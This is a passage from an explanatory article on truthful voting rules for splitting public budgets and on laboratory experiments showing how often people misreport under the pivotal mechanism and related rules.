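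None of this protects against fake voters. If Carl registers a second name and submits his honest split under both names, the rule gives him his ideal of $300 for each item.

### What fairness costs

The utilitarian rule uses a different phantom path, in which the phantoms rise one at a time, each going from zero to the whole budget before the next one starts. This rule is truthful and maximizes the total overlap, meaning the number of dollars spent as each voter wanted, added up over all voters. But if 100 voters want everything spent on one item and 99 want everything spent on another, the first item gets the whole budget. The independent markets rule would give it 100/199, or just over half. Freeman and colleagues call a rule proportional if, whenever every voter wants a single item, it splits the budget in proportion to the number of voters who want each one.

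Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, measure how much total overlap a rule loses by being proportional. They rank one rule above another if its total overlap is at least as large for every possible set of votes. The utilitarian rule ranks highest among all phantom rules. The best proportional one is their new rule, UtilProp, which raises the phantoms one at a time, as the utilitarian rule does, but stops each at its evenly spaced position. Two earlier proportional rules, Ladder and PiecewiseUniform, rank above independent markets, though neither ranks above the other. The next table gives the total overlap in three cases.

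| | Utilitarian | UtilProp | Independent markets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, Ben and Carl, $600 | $1,500 | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| Fay, Gus and Hugo, $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,900 |
| 100 voters, $1,000: 10 want the same project, 90 each want a different one | $10,000 | $1,900 | $1,900 |

The last row is the worst case for 100 voters. Any proportional rule gives the shared project only $100, and the total falls by a factor of 5.3. For *n* voters, the factor can reach about *n*/(2√*n* − 1). UtilProp's loss never exceeds this, but under independent markets the loss can grow in proportion to *n*. A larger total isn't always better, though, because the utilitarian rule reaches its $10,000 by spending nothing on what 90 of the 100 voters want.

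These factors also depend on measuring welfare by overlap. If 99 voters want only gravel and one wants half a percent spent on trees, UtilProp grants that half a percent. The total overlap hardly changes, but the total distance from people's ideals becomes 99 times as large as under the utilitarian rule. The ranking of the rules is the same under both measures.

Proportionality has a second drawback. Under independent markets, moving $100 from the library to parks would benefit Gus and leave Fay and Hugo no worse off. The three could get this result by all submitting the new split, so coalitions can manipulate the rule. Cembrano and colleagues cite a proof that no truthful rule can be proportional and also rule out such missed improvements. Among phantom rules, only the utilitarian one rules them out.

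Proportionality also guarantees little, because it applies only when every voter wants a single item. A stronger version gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget, which they may spend only on items that end up with no more than they wanted. Cembrano and colleagues prove that no truthful rule that treats items alike can satisfy this version. Suppose $600 is to be split among three items. Dora wants $300, $300 and $0, and Emil wants $200 for each. The stronger version then requires $200 for each item. If Dora instead claims to want $250, $175 and $175, it requires that split, and the amount spent as she really wants rises from $400 to $425.

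### When distance isn't what voters care about

All these proofs assume that a dollar too much or too little matters equally on every item. With two items, single-peaked preferences are enough to keep a median rule truthful, but with three they are not. Fay's lie lowered parks from $400 to $250, raised roads from $400 to $500, and raised the library from $200 to $250. If a dollar for the library matters more than five times as much to her as a dollar for anything else, she benefits from the lie.

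Even with two items, some reasonable preferences don't have a single peak. Suppose Carl now wants the whole $600 spent on gravel but thinks a half-surfaced lane is a waste of money. The other two want $0 and $300 for gravel. Independent markets gives gravel $300 if Carl is honest and $200 if he claims to want none, so he is better off lying.

Chen and Wang cite a 1991 theorem by Lin Zhou on decisions about several public goods at once. If voters can have any smooth preferences in which a mixture of two results is never worse than the worse of the two, the only truthful rules are dictatorships. Other truthful rules are possible only when all the results a rule can produce lie along a single line, as they do when a median divides money between two items.

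The set of possible results matters too. Chen and Wang study choices on the surface of a sphere, where the average of two results isn't a possible result, as with an index whose weights must always give it the same variance. In two or three dimensions, truthfulness and a modest efficiency requirement again leave only drawing a ballot at random. With four or more dimensions, small committees can sometimes reach a truthful compromise. *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers* (2026) attributes the difference to medians, which exist on a line but not on this kind of curved surface.

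### Money in whole units

Some budgets, such as a workshop's hours or a university's professorships, can't easily be split into fractional amounts. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke, 2025) studies what happens when the result has to be in whole units.

The independent markets rule is truthful when the budget can be divided exactly, but rounding its result to whole units makes it manipulable under several standard rounding methods. The gain from misreporting must come from the rounding, where a small shift in the exact result can move a whole unit. Rounding the utilitarian result is truthful with one of these methods, which rounds every amount down and gives the leftover units to the items that lost the largest fractions.

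A more general solution builds the rounding into the phantoms by giving each item its own phantoms and moving only one phantom at a time, by one unit. The total of the medians then grows by at most one unit per step, so it can't jump past the budget. Every rule of this kind is truthful if the voters also submit whole numbers. The order in which the phantoms move favors some items over others, but some favoritism is unavoidable, for example when two voters want different items and there is only one unit to give.

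These rules treat each item separately, ignoring which votes came from the same person. Suppose one voter wants a unit for each of the first two items, another wants a unit for each of the last two, and there are two units. The rule may give both units to the first voter's items and none to the second's. Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues considered a modest requirement: if a group is large enough to deserve one unit and its members all want some of the same item, at least one of them should get something they wanted. A computer search showed that no truthful rule that ignores voters' names can always meet this requirement, even with three voters, four items and three units. The human-readable proof considers 45 different sets of votes and applies truthfulness 203 times.

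If voters can submit fractional splits but the result must be in whole units, the only truthful rules that can produce every result are dictatorships. The simplest case is one unit and three items, such as the town's choice between a park, a library and a pool. Voters who must give the whole unit to one item dislike the other two equally under the distance measure. Voting for their favorite is therefore always best when the option with the most votes wins. But a voter with an ideal of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 also has a second choice. Fractional ideals allow every possible ranking of the three options, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues use an extension of that theorem to cover larger budgets.

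Requiring whole-unit allocations weakens truthfulness only slightly when the budget is large. The organizer can round each vote to the nearest whole-unit split and then apply one of the truthful rules. A voter who lies can then bring the result closer to their ideal by at most one unit per item. With three departments and a budget of 1,000 units, the gain is at most three units.

### Rules that are nearly truthful in large groups

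The phantom rules assume that every voter has an ideal split and would object to spending more than that on an item. But many residents want as much money as possible for the things they like. With such voters, a fair division, which economists call a core solution, gives no group reason to complain. For example, a third of the voters shouldn't be able to find a plan for the whole budget that gives each of them more than three times the benefit they now get. One way to find a core solution is to choose the split that gives the largest product of all the voters' benefits.

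People can manipulate this rule by free riding. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl share a $600 budget, and each benefits in proportion to the money spent on things they like. All three like a $300 street lamp, and each also has a project that only they care about. If they are honest, the rule funds the lamp and gives each private project $100, so each of them sees $400 spent on things they like. If Carl denies any interest in the lamp, the rule still funds it, because Ana and Ben like it, but gives the other $300 to his project. He now sees $600 spent on things he likes, and Ana and Ben see $300 each.

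In a large group, a little randomness can make such lies nearly useless. Differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's data, adds enough noise that one person's report hardly affects the odds of any result. If your report hardly affects the odds, lying can't gain you much either. Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016), in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, used this idea to design a rule that is approximately truthful and approximately fair. But its fairness errors could grow with the number of voters, and the rule was hard to run in practice, according to Kananian, Sujanani and Zahedi (2026), in *Asymptotically Fair and Truthful Allocation of Public Goods*. Their own algorithm, PPGA, works like this:

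1. Voters report how much they benefit from spending on each project.
2. For each voter, the computer finds the split that best balances that voter's benefit against staying close to the group's current split.
3. It averages these splits and adds a small random amount to each project. The result becomes the group's new split.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, averages the group's splits, and adjusts the result if it breaks the budget.

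One voter can move the average in step 3 by at most an amount proportional to one over the number of voters, so a small amount of noise is enough to hide that voter's influence. Kananian and colleagues prove that both the gain from lying and the unfairness go to zero as the number of voters grows, provided that the number of projects grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters. They assume that everyone's benefit rises smoothly with spending and that extra money never becomes more valuable as spending increases, which excludes projects such as a bridge that is useless until it is finished.

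They tested PPGA on ballots from 12 participatory budgeting elections in Polish cities, including Warsaw, Wrocław and Gdańsk, with between 10,711 and 95,899 voters. Residents had approved whole projects, and the researchers treated each approval as a wish for as much spending on that project as possible. Compared with the exact core solution, PPGA lowered the average benefit by less than 3 percent and, by their figures, moved at most about 2.4 percent of the budget between projects. The noise hurt voters with unusual tastes more. In one Warsaw district with 134 projects, the most in the sample, the least satisfied voter got about 1.6 percent of their best possible benefit under the exact solution and about 0.1 percent under PPGA.

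The test assumed every ballot was honest, so it measured what is lost by adding the protection, not whether people would lie. The guarantee was also loose, because the researchers set the limit on gains from lying at about 0.3, so an honest voter is guaranteed only about 70 percent of what the best lie would bring. A single voter among 50,000 could probably gain far less than the limit allows, but the proof doesn't establish this. The limit also falls very slowly as voters are added, in proportion to one over the logarithm of their number. Halving it means squaring the number of voters, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

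### Votes that reveal which projects are good

*Truth-revealing* has another meaning in recent work on participatory budgeting. In *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting*, Han, Ivaniuk and colleagues (2026) ask whether voting can identify which projects will turn out well. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, residents choose from about 20 projects with brief descriptions and no detailed plans, so nobody can be sure which ones will work. In the model, all voters share the goal of choosing the best set of projects, but each has a rough impression of every project's quality.

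If everyone votes according to their impressions and all projects cost the same, several common rules become almost certain to find the best set of projects as the number of voters grows. But if the most expensive project costs twice as much as the cheapest, no rule can guarantee more than two-thirds of the best possible quality, and if costs can differ without limit, no rule can guarantee more than half. In simulations with made-up data, the rules usually did much better than these worst cases.

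Han and colleagues then find that voting according to one's impression is an equilibrium only in rare special cases. Suppose three people decide on one project by majority vote. Everyone knows that 80 percent of such projects turn out well, and each person's impression is right 60 percent of the time. If the other two vote on their impressions, your vote matters only when they disagree, and then their impressions cancel out. Even if your impression is unfavorable, the project has a 73 percent chance of turning out well, so you do better by voting for it.

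This has little to do with free riding, because nobody in the model gains at anyone else's expense. It also means a city can't assume residents with a common goal will report what they know. The phantom rules don't solve this problem, because they are designed for voters who already know what they want.

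## Do people tell the truth when truth is their best strategy?

Under the pivotal mechanism, which charges people only when their report changes the decision, nobody can gain by lying on their own. To test whether people notice this, economists run experiments in which they assign each subject a value, the sum the subject will earn if the group goes ahead with a project. Subjects then send reports under the mechanism's rules, and the experimenter can identify every lie by comparing the reports with the true values.

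In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) explained the pivot process to groups of five or ten subjects, each of whom knew only their own value. Fewer than 10 percent of the reports were honest. This was much worse than they had expected, even compared with earlier tests of similar rules, and they left the cause open.

### Lies that cost nothing

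Mori and Kawagoe (2001) offered an explanation for misreporting. Under the pivotal mechanism, honesty is never worse than any other report, but in any given situation some lies are just as good. Suppose a project costs 20, which two people would split equally, and is worth 9 to one of them. If the other reports 7, any report from 0 to 12 stops the project at no charge. If the other reports 11, every possible report costs this person 1, either as a loss on the project or as a tax. To see that 9 is the best report, the person has to compare it with the alternatives for everything the other might report.

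Most people don't tell the truth even when it is their best strategy. They guess what the others will report and choose a report that suits the guess. In *行動メカニズム・デザインに関する概説*, a review of experiments on this question, Kawagoe (2022) points out that a lie can be a perfectly good reply to a wrong guess, and that no rule for a yes-or-no project can avoid this problem.

Mori and Kawagoe tested their explanation by varying how much information subjects had. When subjects heard only the rule, about 16 percent of reports were honest. In another condition, each subject played with a variety of values, and the lies became smaller. In a third, subjects also received a detailed table of what they would earn for every combination of reports. The honest share rose to 47 percent, so about half the reports were still false even though subjects could look up the best one.

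### Forgetting the tax

Soyama and Mori (2007), in *意思決定環境の変化とピボタル・メカニズム下の個人の戦略選択行動*, tested whether people understand the rule but overlook the tax. Ten students in Nagoya each played against a computer whose reports the experimenters had fixed in advance. Values and reports could only be 3, 9 or 15, and the student and the computer split the cost equally.

Suppose the project costs 22, so each side pays 11, and the student's value is 9. A student who forgets the tax sees only a loss of 2 if the project goes ahead, and reports 3 to stop it. If the computer reports 15, the lie stops the project, but the student owes a tax of 4. If the project costs 14, a student who makes the same mistake reports 15 instead of 9. Soyama and Mori classified the students by what they usually reported for each value.

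| Cost of the project | Most that forgetting the tax can cost | Honest reports | Students who usually reported honestly | Students who ignored the tax | Other students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 | 2 | 66% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 82% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 2 | 74% | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 16 | 4 | 88% | 7 | 0 | 3 |

Students told the truth more often when misreporting cost them more, so some may work out the tax only when it is worth the trouble. But the costlier mistakes always came in the later rounds, so the students may instead have learned from the earlier rounds. Soyama and Mori think the students in the last column either had no plan or stuck to one number for no clear reason.

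Eleven other students first worked through four sample calculations. They then reported honestly 59 percent of the time when the cost was 22 and 52 percent when it was 14, less often than students who had no practice. When the same eleven received payoff tables, the honest share rose to 91 percent at both costs.

The 91 percent figure deserves some caution. The tables came after 24 rounds of play. With only three possible reports, a student guessing at random would also report truthfully a third of the time. The paper lists identical choice frequencies for every student at both costs, which looks like a copying error, so one of the two figures may be wrong.

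### Pairs with a payoff table

Homma, Wakayama and colleagues (2017), in *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, gave 160 students in Tokyo only a payoff table, without explaining the rule behind it. The students played 20 rounds in pairs, with changing partners. The project cost 20 and was worth 9 to one partner and 13 to the other, so building it would gain the pair 2.

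Half of the students had tables based on the pivotal mechanism, with equal cost shares. The other half had tables for voluntary contributions, which work like crowdfunding pledges with a target of 20. Within each half, some students could see their partner's payoffs and others saw only their own.

Honest partners together keep only half of the possible gain under the pivotal mechanism here. Each pays 10, so the partner with the lower value loses 1. The other partner changes the decision and gains 2 after paying a tax of 1. Because reports had to be whole numbers, the lower-value partner could also report 8 instead of the true value of 9 without risk, since both reports earn that partner the same whatever the other does. But reporting 8 raises the other partner's tax to 2, which leaves the two with no combined gain.

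Voluntary contributions have an easy solution if both partners know the values. A sensible partner offers less than the project is worth to them, so the highest sensible offers are 8 and 12, which add up to 20 and leave each partner with a gain of 1.

| | Voluntary, payoffs visible | Pivotal, payoffs visible | Voluntary, payoffs hidden | Pivotal, payoffs hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs that built the project | 79% | Over 92% | 26% | Over 92% |
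| Lower-value partner made the predicted choice | 94% | 74% | 52% | 85% |
| Higher-value partner made the predicted choice | 82% | 82% | 42% | 87% |

The pivotal mechanism led to better decisions, by a wide margin when students couldn't see their partner's payoffs. When they could, its lead was too small to be significant in most single rounds, but it was significant across all rounds together in the version published in 2022.

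Voluntary contributions produced higher total welfare than the pivotal mechanism when payoffs were visible, and there was no clear difference when they were hidden. Pairs using the pivotal mechanism nearly always built the project, but the lower-value partner chose 8 more than half the time, and the tax then took everything the pair had gained. Voluntary contributions were also better at leaving nobody worse off, in both conditions. Students using the pivotal mechanism could hardly have avoided leaving someone worse off, because the lower-value partner loses 1 even when everyone is honest.

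### Generous lies and spiteful ones

For the 2022 version, Homma and colleagues also ran the experiment with the rules explained in words, and with both partners knowing both values. They sorted the students who used the pivotal mechanism by how they behaved over the 20 rounds.

| | Rule explained in words | Payoff table only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly chose a best report | 27 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
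| Reported too much | 3 | 6 |
| Reported too little | 3 | 2 |
| Other patterns | 7 | 7 |

The table did not help students here, although it did in the experiments by Mori and his coauthors. Students had only one partner and knew that partner's value, so the rule may have been simple enough to follow without a table.

The students who reported too much all had the lower value. By reporting 10 or more instead of 9, they freed their partner from the tax. They lost nothing by this unless the partner reported 10 or less. One student did it in all 20 rounds. The students who reported too little all had the higher value. They stopped the project, giving up 1 or 2 to spare their partner a loss of 1.

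Homma and colleagues suggest that these students disliked being ahead. When both students report honestly, the higher-value student ends up with 22 and the partner with 19. If the higher-value student stops the project, both have 20. A student would prefer that outcome if they were willing to give up more than two-thirds of a unit of their own to shrink their lead by one unit. Homma and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, and the experiment wasn't designed to test motives.

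The payoff-table experiment gives a little more evidence about motives, because some students could see how their choice affected their partner and others could not. Lower-value students chose 10 in 70 of 400 cases when they could see their partner's payoff, and in at most nine when they couldn't. Most of those who chose it knew they were doing their partner a favor.

The same comparison offers little evidence of spite. Kawagoe's review mentions researchers who attribute overbidding to spite in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, because a bidder who can't win can still make the winner pay more. In the Tokyo experiment, a lower-value student could hurt the partner without losing anything by choosing 8 instead of 9. Students chose 8 in 224 cases when they could see the harm and in 213 when they couldn't. Only 20 students played this role in each condition, so the comparison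 could have missed a few spiteful people.

### Lies for gain

People have little opportunity to gain by lying under the pivotal mechanism unless they work together. AGV is only Bayesian truthful, so people can gain by lying if others lie too. Hoffmann and Renes told subjects in Mannheim that honesty was best if the other two members of their group were honest, but about 30 percent of reports were still false.

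Some of these lies look like attempts to gain. When the possible values were −3, −1, 1 and 3, subjects with a value of 1 or −1 exaggerated it to 3 or −3 in about a third of their reports, which gives a person more say in the decision. Other lies are much harder to explain. Across the three main versions of the experiment, people whom the project would hurt claimed that it would help them in 49 of 306 reports. People whom it would help made the opposite error in only three of about 280. Reporting the wrong sign makes an unwanted project more likely, and Hoffmann and Renes could see no way for it to raise a person's expected earnings.

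Hoffmann and Renes doubt that confusion caused the false reports. A quarter of the subjects made at least one, and such reports were about as common late in the experiment as early on. In an extra session with 18 people, where every negative report had the same effect, only two of 57 reports from people with negative values had the wrong sign. The two researchers say they have no explanation.

Hoffmann and Renes calculated how much of the possible gain each type of lie would have destroyed by itself, and in all three versions these odd reports did more damage than the exaggerations.

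| Possible values | Lost through exaggerating or understating | Lost through reporting the wrong sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | 8% | 23% |
| −3, −1, 1, 7 | 6% | 11% |
| −7, −1, 1, 3 | 18% | 21% |

Under majority voting, the same subjects voted in line with their values 89 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the value.

Collusion is the obvious way to gain under the pivotal mechanism, as when Fay and Gus both reported 20 for a project worth 1 to each of them. *The pivotal mechanism revisited* (2025) describes an experiment in which the two halves of each group wanted opposite things. Everyone knew everyone's preferences, and one half had a simple way to collude. There was little sign that its members did so without talking, and the result changed only when the experimenters let members of each half communicate.

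### A Swedish census project

A project can succeed even when people have known reasons to lie. In 1982, Bohm, who had run the television experiment in Stockholm, reported on a Swedish government census project. It went ahead even though the government shared out its cost in a way that gave participants reason to misstate what the project was worth to them.

That doesn't mean the participants were honest. Ana, too, could hide $60 of her value for the street lamp without stopping the purchase. Some people's overstatements may also cancel out others' understatements.

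In *A Mechanism for Allocating the Expenses of Public Goods*, Yang analyzed the Swedish rule in theory and proposed two changes. The first randomizes whether a participant has reason to overstate or understate, which weakens both incentives. The second makes honesty at least as good as any lie, whatever the others report. The pivotal mechanism gives participants the same weak kind of incentive, so the laboratory results are a reason to doubt that the second change would be enough by itself to produce honest reports.

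### Choosing a rule before and after

Even people who would report honestly may not agree to use the rule. Hoffmann and Renes let subjects choose between two rules at a time, and the computer applied the choice of one randomly selected group member, so nobody could gain by pretending to prefer a different rule. Subjects chose before learning their value in the first 12 rounds and after learning it in the last six. The table shows how often they preferred each rule to a guarantee of no project when the possible values were −3, −1, 1 and 3.

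| Rule | Before learning their value | After learning that the project would help them | After learning that it would hurt them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGV | 77% | 90% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 88% | 95% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 46% | 95% | 0% |

Without the guarantee, people who disliked the project were much more willing to choose AGV, because they would rather have a say than leave the decision to a coin toss. Between 73 and 87 percent of all subjects chose AGV over the coin toss, even though they already knew their values.

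More people preferred AGV to majority voting when its theoretical advantage was larger. Before learning their value, 36 percent preferred AGV when its advantage was 6 percent (symmetric values), 42 percent when it was 16 percent (highest value 7), and 70 percent when it was 81 percent (lowest value −7). People who chose AGV were less likely to report a value with the wrong sign when they used it, so letting a group choose its rule may select for people who understand the rule.

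Hoffmann and Renes conclude that a group should settle its decision rule, for example in a constitution, before anyone knows which project is coming. Otherwise, it may need the power to compel people to take part.

### Small groups and assigned values

Most of these subjects were students deciding in twos or threes, and some played against a computer. The sums were also small. In the 2022 Tokyo experiment, students earned a fixed amount plus 177 yen per point in one round drawn at random from 20. A lie that lost a student a point in one round therefore lowered expected pay by about 9 yen, or 9 cents at the exchange rate Homma and colleagues used. People might think harder about a tax bill, although a real one would also be harder to work out.

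The voluntary rule's good results with visible payoffs probably depend on the use of pairs and on the numbers chosen. Homma and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Marks and Croson in which groups of five received an explanation of the rule instead of a payoff table. They made the right decision 48 percent of the time when they knew one another's values and 54 percent when they didn't. Five people can divide a cost in many ways, while the Tokyo pairs had only one sensible division.

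The yes-or-no decision may have made the pivotal mechanism look worse than it is. In a 2006 experiment by Healy, also cited by Homma and colleagues, groups of five could choose any amount of the good, and a version of VCG was the most efficient of five rules.

Experimenters also tell subjects exactly what a project is worth to them, whereas residents would have to work out for themselves what a street lamp is worth, and might not know to within $50. Payoff tables depend on these values too, so a planner who doesn't know them would have to print a table for every value a resident might have and let each resident find the right one.

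Results from pairs also reveal little about large groups, where one report rarely changes the decision. Almost any lie is harmless to the person who tells it, so people who report carelessly get no feedback to learn from. If thousands of people report carelessly and their errors lean the same way, the group can still make the wrong decision.

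## Can better rules or explanations make people report honestly?

Most subjects misreported when experimenters explained the pivotal mechanism in words, and about half still misreported when they had a table of payoffs. Economists have since tried changing the rule, the wording of the choices, and what people can see while they decide. Only some of these experiments involve public goods.

### Removing the other equilibria

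Under a strategy-proof rule, honesty is always an equilibrium, but often not the only one. Suppose two people use the pivotal mechanism to decide on a project with a net value of −6 to the first and 8 to the second. If both are honest, they build it. If the first reports −15 and the second reports 0, they don't, and neither can gain by changing their report alone. The second would have to pay a tax of 15 for something worth 8, and the first already has what they want. Both are better off than if they had been honest, because building would leave the first person 6 worse off and the second only 2 better off after tax.

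Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, propose using only rules that don't have such equilibria. They call a rule secure if honesty is a dominant strategy and every equilibrium leads to the same decision and payments as honesty. Under a strategy-proof rule, any set of false reports is an equilibrium if nobody would gain by switching to the truth, so all such sets must lead to the honest outcome too. This means that a lie that leaves the liar no worse off can't affect anyone else. The pivotal mechanism isn't secure. When A, B and C valued a project at 6, 7 and 25, A could report 0 instead of 6 without losing anything, but this raised C's tax from 7 to 13.

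A secure rule is possible when two people choose an amount of something, such as a park's opening hours. Suppose each person has an ideal number of hours, and their loss in dollars is the square of the difference between that ideal and the actual hours. The park opens for the average of the two reported ideals, and each person pays the square of the difference between that average and the other's report. Misreporting your ideal then costs you half the square of the misstatement, so overstating it by four hours costs you $8, whatever the other person reports.

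Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, compared this rule with the pivotal mechanism. Saijo and Yamato (2007) describe the experiment in detail in *セキュア遂行*, a Japanese article. Eighty students in Tokyo and at Purdue University in Indiana played in pairs and changed partners every round. They saw payoff tables with 25 numbered choices but no explanation of the rule. Half had tables for the pivotal mechanism, with a project worth −6 to one player and 8 to the other. The other half had tables for the secure rule, with ideals of 12 and 17.

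Both partners chose a dominant strategy in 90 of 180 pairs under the pivotal mechanism and in 146 of 180 under the secure rule. The secure rule did better even though only one of its 25 choices was dominant, compared with two under the pivotal mechanism.

These results support the secure rule better than the theory behind it. Only one of the 180 pivotal pairs reached an equilibrium where the project failed. In another 60, at least one partner misreported, but the pair still built the project and neither partner could have done better by changing only their own report. The project also failed in 29 pairs that were not in equilibrium. A simpler explanation is that most lies under the pivotal mechanism cost nothing, while under the secure rule lies of more than one unit always cost something. Soyama and Mori's students in Nagoya also reported honestly more often when a mistake could cost them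 more.

### Few rules for public goods are secure

Saijo and colleagues find that no secure rule for a yes-or-no project always makes the efficient decision. Many different values for a street lamp lead to the same decision, so people can lie about theirs without changing the outcome. Removing payments doesn't solve the problem. Under the median vote on library hours, three residents who want 20, 40 and 60 hours could all vote for 20, and none of them could change the result by switching their own vote.

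A secure rule is easier to design when the good can be provided in any amount and people's values differ only by a single number, such as their ideal amount. A lie then always changes the amount provided, and every rule with Groves payments is secure. If each person's loss is the squared distance from their ideal amount, as in the park example, Groves payments can also balance exactly for three or more people. A town could then have a secure rule without wasting money, but only if it knew that everybody's values had this shape.

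Nishizaki (2016), in *Securely Implementable Social Choice Functions in Divisible and Non-Excludable Public Good Economies*, shows how much depends on that knowledge. He allows any values that rise with the amount of the good at a decreasing rate, and requires payments to cover the cost. The only secure rules are then those that let one person decide or always provide the same amount.

### Making the best strategy obvious

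Suppose a painting is worth $24 to you. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, you may win nothing by bidding $24, and you may get the painting for $5 by bidding $20. To see that $24 is still the better bid, you have to compare the two for every amount the others might bid. The choice is easier if the price rises steadily until only one bidder is left. When it reaches $20, you can leave with nothing or stay, and staying can't make you worse off as long as you leave at $24.

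In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li used this difference to define a stricter standard than strategy-proofness. A strategy is obviously dominant if, whenever you might depart from it, the worst result of sticking to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if everyone has such a strategy.

The pivotal mechanism doesn't meet this standard. If C's net value is 15, C may gain nothing from an honest report, while a report of 5 may get C the project without any tax. A threshold rule meets the standard if the planner asks each person whether they would pay a fixed price. If Dora's gate is worth $80 to her and her price is $50, she gains either $30 or nothing by saying yes, and nothing by saying no.

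*Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024) tested whether people report more honestly when honesty is obviously their best strategy. Pairs of students in Texas divided 20 units, and each student lost a point for every unit between their share and their ideal. Each student knew both ideals. If both wanted more than half, or both wanted less, the rule gave each of them 10. Otherwise, the student whose ideal was closer to 10 got their ideal share and the other got the rest.

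The units were private shares, but with two people the problem is mathematically the same as choosing one public number, because one person's share fixes the other's. The first person's share is the median of that person's ideal, 20 minus the other's ideal, and 10. If the ideals are 17 and 5, the first person gets 15, the median of 17, 15 and 10. This is the same kind of rule as a median with phantom votes, so the results should carry over fairly well to a vote on something like library hours.

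The researchers tested four versions of the rule on 160 students.

| Version | Pairs that reached the intended division | Honest reports | Best replies to the partner's report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both report at once | 49% | 35% | 71% |
| One reports first, and the other sees it | 54% | 35% first, 37% second | 61% first, 86% second |
| Obviously strategy-proof, in steps | 44% | At most 46% | 62% |
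| Both see each other's tentative reports | 74% | 50% | 88% |

When both students in a pair reported at the same time, best replies were twice as common as honest reports. For example, two students with ideals of 3 and 4 would each get 10 if both reported honestly, and neither could change this by reporting any other number up to 10. Pairs often reached the right result with false reports, as they did under the pivotal mechanism.

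In the obviously strategy-proof version, both students start at 10 and ask for 9, 10 or 11. If one wants more and the other wants less, the division moves one unit at a time until one of them stops it. Moving toward your ideal and stopping there is an obviously dominant strategy, and students made the right choice at 68 percent of single steps. But reaching the intended division could take up to seven steps, and fewer than half of the students got every step right. Mistakes also did more harm than when both reported at once, because fewer of them still led to the right division. The difference between 44 and 49 percent could be due to chance, but there is no sign that obviousness helped.

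Bó and Hakimov (2022), in *Pick-an-Object Mechanisms*, got a better result when they tested rules for assigning objects to people. Subjects played most honestly under the obviously strategy-proof versions. They chose correctly 93 percent of the time when the best move was to take their favorite object from a list, but only 56 percent when it was to pass and wait for something better. Although assigning objects isn't a public-good problem, both experiments suggest that people handle a single simple choice much better than a plan with several steps.

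That favors the fixed-price question, which takes one step. Its drawback is that threshold rules turn down many worthwhile projects, especially in large groups.

### Calling a lie a lie

Many people dislike lying even when it pays. A review of 90 papers, cited in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026), found that subjects in laboratory games where nobody can check their reports give up about three-quarters of what they could gain by lying. Brown, Park and Velez ran an experiment to test whether a designer can use this dislike of lying.

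In their hiring experiment, two workers each knew whether they were a beginner or an expert, and reported one or the other. The reports determined their pay and tasks. A beginner earned the same whether they lied or told the truth, whatever the other worker did. But claiming to be an expert gave the other worker $2 more and cost a third subject, who played the employer, $2. Similarly, the lower-value students in Tokyo lost little or nothing when they overstated their value to free a partner from the pivotal tax.

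Workers typed "Option A" or "Option B" in one version and "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert" in the other. The payoffs were identical, but beginners chose the honest option 20 percent of the time with the neutral labels and 65 percent with the explicit ones. Sixteen of 24 workers claimed to be experts in all ten paid rounds with the neutral labels, and four did so with the explicit ones.

Brown, Park and Velez also made lying slightly risky by letting workers leave the question blank. A beginner who lied could lose money, but only if the other worker left it blank, which happened less than 5 percent of the time. With neutral labels, beginners lied about 12 percentage points less often when blanks were allowed, a difference that could be due to chance. Lying cost at most about nine cents on average, so the experiment doesn't show whether wording would still matter more than money if the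 stakes were higher.

The effect may be smaller for public goods. Workers knew for certain whether they were beginners, so a false statement was plainly a lie, but a resident who thinks a lamp is worth somewhere between $70 and $120 can write $120 without feeling dishonest. Wording also doesn't help people who misreport because they misunderstand the rule. Bohm's television experiment involved a public good and an appeal to honesty, but the appeal's effect is unclear.

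### A rule for people who reason differently

Another approach is to accept that people don't all reason the way theory assumes and to look for a rule that works anyway. Masuda, Okano and Saijo (2013), in *The Minimum Approval Mechanism Implements the Efficient Public Good Allocation*, designed one for two people who can each contribute to a public good:

1. Each person privately chooses a contribution.
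2. Each sees the other's choice and approves or disapproves of it.
3. If both approve, they contribute what they chose. If either disapproves, both contribute the smaller of the two amounts.

Suppose Dora and Emil have $10 each, and every dollar contributed is worth 70 cents to each of them. Without the rule, neither would contribute, because giving a dollar returns only 70 cents to the giver. If both gave everything, each would end up with $14.

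Suppose Dora chooses $6 and Emil chooses $2. If she approves, she ends up with $9.60 and he gets $13.60. If she disapproves, both give $2 and end up with $10.80, so she disapproves. If Emil had matched her $6, each would have ended up with $12.40. Choosing less than the other person only lowers both contributions, so both may as well choose $10.

People can reach this conclusion in several ways. They can work backwards from the approval stage, as above. They can choose the amount they would regret least, or the best reply to a partner who picks at random. Some may notice that both will give the same amount, and look for the best result among equal contributions. In theory, the rule also works if people make random errors, as long as the errors become rare.

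Masuda and colleagues tested the rule on students in Osaka, who had 24 tokens per round and played 19 rounds, each with a different partner.

| Rule | Average contribution | Pairs in which both gave everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No approval stage | 10.2% | 0 of 570 |
| Disapproval cancels both contributions | 28.4% | 7 of 540 |
| Disapproval lowers both to the smaller amount | 94.9% | 475 of 570 |
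| Same, but only the person who chose more can disapprove | 89.9% | 424 of 570 |

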